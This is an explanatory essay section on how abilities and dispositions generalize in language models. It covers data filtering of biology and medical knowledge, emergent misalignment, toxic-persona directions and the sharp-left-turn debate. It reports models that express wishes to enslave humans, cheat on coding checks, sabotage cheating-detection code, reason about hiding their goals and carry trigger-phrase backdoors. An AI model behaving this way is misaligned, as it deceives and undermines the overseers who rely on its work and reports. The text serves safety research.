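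Under mutualism, other abilities should partly make up for the missing text. In the example with sixteen abilities and couplings of 0.05, filtering means lowering one ability's resource limit, K. If K falls from 3 to almost zero, the sum of the limits, S, falls from 48 to 45. The filtered ability then falls only from 12 to 8.6 (0.2 × 45/1.05), and each of the others falls to 11.4.

Under sampling theory, a model doesn't learn any process that only the removed text would have taught. This also weakens neighbouring skills that use those processes, but not unrelated skills.

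In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering out pretraining documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark that tests knowledge related to biological weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent, and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50. To limit such shortcuts, they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability.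 On that version the filtered models performed at chance. Filtering did not appear to lower their scores on general knowledge, common sense or reading.

When the researchers trained the filtered models further on unrelated encyclopedia articles, the models' scores on the dangerous biology stayed the same. Models that had learned the material and then had it suppressed quickly recovered it after the same training. The filtered models even resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 training steps on relevant scientific text.

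This is evidence against the partial regrowth that the simple mutualism equation predicts, but it is a weak test of the theory. General ability doesn't let a model work out which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment. Better reasoning should help a model learn such facts faster from text that contains them, but the encyclopedia articles didn't contain them.

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The filter had removed the facts but not the reading and reasoning skills needed to use them. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore still be able to help with dangerous biology.

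### What happens to neighbouring subjects

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove models' medical knowledge while keeping their knowledge of biology. In models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, they compared discarding whole training documents with removing only the tokens that a classifier marked as medical. After either kind of filtering, the largest models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. With token filtering, biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other sciences and the humanities didn't change. Scores fell most in the subjects closest to medicine, as sampling theory predicts.

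They also measured how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about one thirtieth. The first figure is an extrapolation, since the largest model used only about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. But the gap between filtered and unfiltered models clearly grew with size under both methods. If general ability could replace the missing training, the gap should have shrunk.

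One worry about filtering is that a model without dangerous knowledge won't recognize a dangerous request. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with token removal refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

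Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. Removing the biology articles made the model worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. It became slightly better at predicting articles on culture, geography and history, because those articles made up more of its training. Removing medicine, chemistry and the environment as well made the model even worse at biology, so it had been learning some biology from those articles. The link between these subjects may come more from overlap in the text than from overlap in the processes the model uses, since an article about a disease usually contains some biology.

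They also tried to confine biology to one part of the network. During training, text labelled as biology could change only a small set of weights in each layer, and the researchers deleted those weights afterwards. The resulting model was worse at biology than either filtered model, but better at the neighbouring subjects than the model that had lost all four. The method also slightly reduced general knowledge, by an amount equivalent to losing about 5 per cent of the training compute.

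A smaller experiment used the same method to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. Unlabelled Spanish text still changed mainly the weights reserved for Spanish. This suggests that once a network has weights reserved for a subject, training on related text tends to change those weights. The experiment shows that developers can build a network in which one subject can be separated from the rest, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a network.

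Filtering seems to work well for dangerous abilities that depend on particular facts. Cyber ability is harder to filter out, because there is no obvious body of text a developer could remove to get a model that programs well but can't find security flaws. None of these three studies tried to remove a skill so closely tied to a useful one.

### Emergent misalignment

Dispositions can spread in much more surprising ways than abilities. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

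The model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. On eight questions that the researchers selected, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed harmful aims or attitudes. On a larger set of questions that they fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent. The original model almost never gave such answers. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

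They compared this model with versions trained on other data:

| Training data | Effect on open questions |
|---|---|
| The same kind of request, answered with secure code | None |
| Insecure code that the user asks for, for example for a security class | Almost none |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Few misaligned answers, but the model complies with many more harmful requests |
| Insecure code only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase | Misaligned answers only when the phrase is present |

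The security class is the most informative comparison because the code is just as insecure, but the assistant is no longer deceiving anyone. So what spreads is something like the attitude the examples imply, rather than a habit of writing bad code.

Later work showed that the effect doesn't depend on code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40 per cent of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

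In these experiments, researchers wrote the bad examples on purpose. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how bad behaviour could spread by accident. They gave a model information about how to cheat in programming exercises, for instance by making the automatic check pass without solving the problem. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on exercises that Anthropic had used to train real models. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with supposed attackers and to reason about hiding its goals. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 per cent of trials.

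When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. As with the security class, the model did the same thing in training, but whether other bad behaviour followed depended on how its actions were described.

### Is there a common cause of bad behaviour?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked inside these models for a pattern of activity common to all the bad behaviour. They measured the average difference in a fine-tuned model's internal activity between misaligned and ordinary answers. This difference gives a direction, a pattern of activity that can be stronger or weaker. Removing this direction from other models fine-tuned on different bad advice eliminated most of their misaligned answers.

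Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a similar pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o. They called it a "toxic persona" because, in ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. They propose that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training on bad advice makes the toxic kind more likely to appear. Training a misaligned model on a few hundred examples of good behaviour was enough to realign it.

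This is much better evidence for a common cause than psychologists have for g, because the researchers identified a variable, changed it directly and saw many behaviours change. Mutualism explains this result poorly, because the other behaviours changed at once, with no further training during which one could have strengthened another.

The toxic persona is probably not the only cause. Wang and colleagues also found other relevant patterns, some related to sarcasm and satire. The model that Betley and colleagues trained to comply with harmful requests rarely volunteered malicious answers, and the model trained on insecure code complied with far fewer harmful requests than that model did. A single factor of badness would have raised both tendencies together. The toxic persona looks more like one of Burt's group factors, shared by many bad behaviours but not all.

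A model trained on bad examples doesn't have to become generally misaligned. Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine by penalizing changes in its answers on other subjects. But general misalignment fitted the bad examples better for the same amount of change to the weights, so ordinary training tends to reach it first.

### The parallel dispute in psychiatry

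Psychiatrists have had a similar argument about people. Someone with one mental disorder is more likely than average to have others, and a statistical factor called p summarizes these correlations, much as g does for test scores. Some researchers think p reflects one underlying vulnerability, while others think symptoms cause one another, as when poor sleep leads to fatigue.

*Common Cause Versus Dynamic Mutualism* (Aristodemou, Kievit and colleagues, 2023) compared the two theories in two large groups. The first was 1,482 young people in Zurich, who answered the same questions at about ages 13, 15, 17 and 20. Their answers gave scores for anxiety and depression, aggression, attention problems and lack of concern for others. The mutualism model fitted better on every measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

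The couplings did not look mutualistic. Of the 36 estimated, 21 were positive and 15 negative, about the split expected by chance. Only five were statistically significant, and two of those were negative. Aristodemou and colleagues suggest that the surveys may have been too far apart to detect effects that take days, such as the effect of poor sleep on fatigue.

The second group was 6,443 European adults, mostly over 50, who answered questions about symptoms of depression in five surveys. Which model fit better depended on the measure used. Six of the eight couplings were positive, but only two were significant, and both were small.

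The mutualism model had another advantage in these comparisons because it let changes in different groups of symptoms correlate for reasons other than coupling. In the depression data, removing those correlations increased the model's misfit (χ²) by about 3,400, while the two models differed by only about 270. The mutualism model's better fit is therefore little evidence that symptoms cause one another. Aristodemou and colleagues conclude that neither theory is enough, and favour combinations in which a general vulnerability makes symptoms more likely to trigger one another.

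They also describe an experiment that could separate the theories. If treating one symptom improves others, the symptoms probably affect each other. If a common cause is responsible, treating one symptom should not change the others.

Emergent misalignment resembles that experiment, except that a behaviour is added instead of removed. Training one bad behaviour did produce others, which by this test would favour mutualism. But the test assumes that the treatment doesn't affect the common cause, and the fine-tuning strengthened the toxic persona, which is the suspected common cause here. The experiment is conclusive, in a patient or a model, only if researchers can measure the suspected cause as well as the symptoms.

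### Do abilities spread further than good behaviour?

In June 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, argued that abilities will generalize further than alignment, the match between an AI system's goals and its developers' intentions. He expects that at some point a system will quickly become good at fields far from its training, such as physics, bioengineering and psychology. This can happen because good reasoning is useful in every field, and because mistakes about the world lead to failures that a system can learn from.

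On this argument, nothing corrects a system's goals in the same way, because a system with the wrong goals can still predict the world perfectly well. Behaviour that looked good during training may then fail just as the system's abilities improve sharply, which Soares calls a sharp left turn. The main analogy is with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes. Human abilities now extend to landing on the Moon, but people's use of contraception shows that their goals differ from what evolution selected for.

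The first half of the argument depends on something like a single core of general ability. If abilities instead depend on many processes, a model will improve in some fields before others, and its developers will have more warning. The uneven gains in finding and exploiting software flaws look more like this second case. But the argument doesn't need g in Spearman's strict sense. Many abilities could also improve together if training removed a bottleneck that most tasks share, or if the couplings between abilities were close to the threshold for runaway growth.

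Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind responded in 2022 by breaking the argument into parts. It requires that abilities generalize to many fields, that alignment methods that used to work then fail, and that people can't step in. In their view, it doesn't require all abilities to generalize at the same time, or to do so suddenly. A gradual version would still be dangerous, though it would leave more time to respond.

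Quintin Pope (2023) rejects the analogy with evolution. Evolution could not pass on what people learned during their lives, so most of that learning was lost until culture began to accumulate it. Pope argues that this accumulation caused the sudden rise in human ability, and that AI training has no comparable lost learning to recover, because developers train the model directly on what they want it to learn. Beren Millidge (2024) argues that alignment may even generalize further than abilities, because recognizing a good outcome is easier than bringing one about, and models learn a lot about human values from ordinary text.

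Emergent misalignment shows that dispositions can spread very widely from a few thousand narrow examples, and the quick recovery in the experiments by Wang and colleagues suggests that good dispositions can spread too. This makes it hard to argue that only abilities generalize. But MacDiarmid and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, which used chat-like prompts, made their cheating model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks with tools. Its abilities carried over to the new setting without the good behaviour, as Soares would expect. None of these models went through a sudden leap in ability, so the central prediction remains untested.

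### How much safety testing is enough?

If a common cause produced all dangerous abilities, or all bad behaviour, a varied sample of tests would be enough to detect them. If a disposition appears in 20 per cent of settings, fourteen settings chosen at random have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one where it appears. If it appears in only 1 per cent of settings, that chance falls to 13 per cent. Bad behaviour that depends on a trigger phrase is even harder to detect, because no ordinary sample of prompts will contain the phrase.

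A broad sample is therefore an efficient way to catch emergent misalignment of the usual kind, provided that it includes long tasks with tools as well as conversation. It would not be enough to assess dangerous abilities. For example, a general capability score would not have shown that Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws but far behind at exploiting them. Under the sampling account, evaluators need to test each dangerous field, along with the skills it shares with harmless ones. For a filtered model, they also need to test what it can do when given the missing facts.

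Under mutualism, training one ability may affect others only after further training, which is another reason to repeat the tests. Emergent misalignment is a more immediate reason, because brief fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour across domains. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots of each model during training, but the UK AI Security Institute ran its cyber tests on an earlier snapshot of Opus 5 than the one released. Customers who fine-tune a model change it again after the official tests are over.

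Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, but monitoring a known internal cause could show when a full set of tests is needed. In some of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona grew stronger even when the share of bad training data was too small for their behavioural tests to find any misalignment. Such a monitor would not detect a disposition with a different cause, or a new ability.
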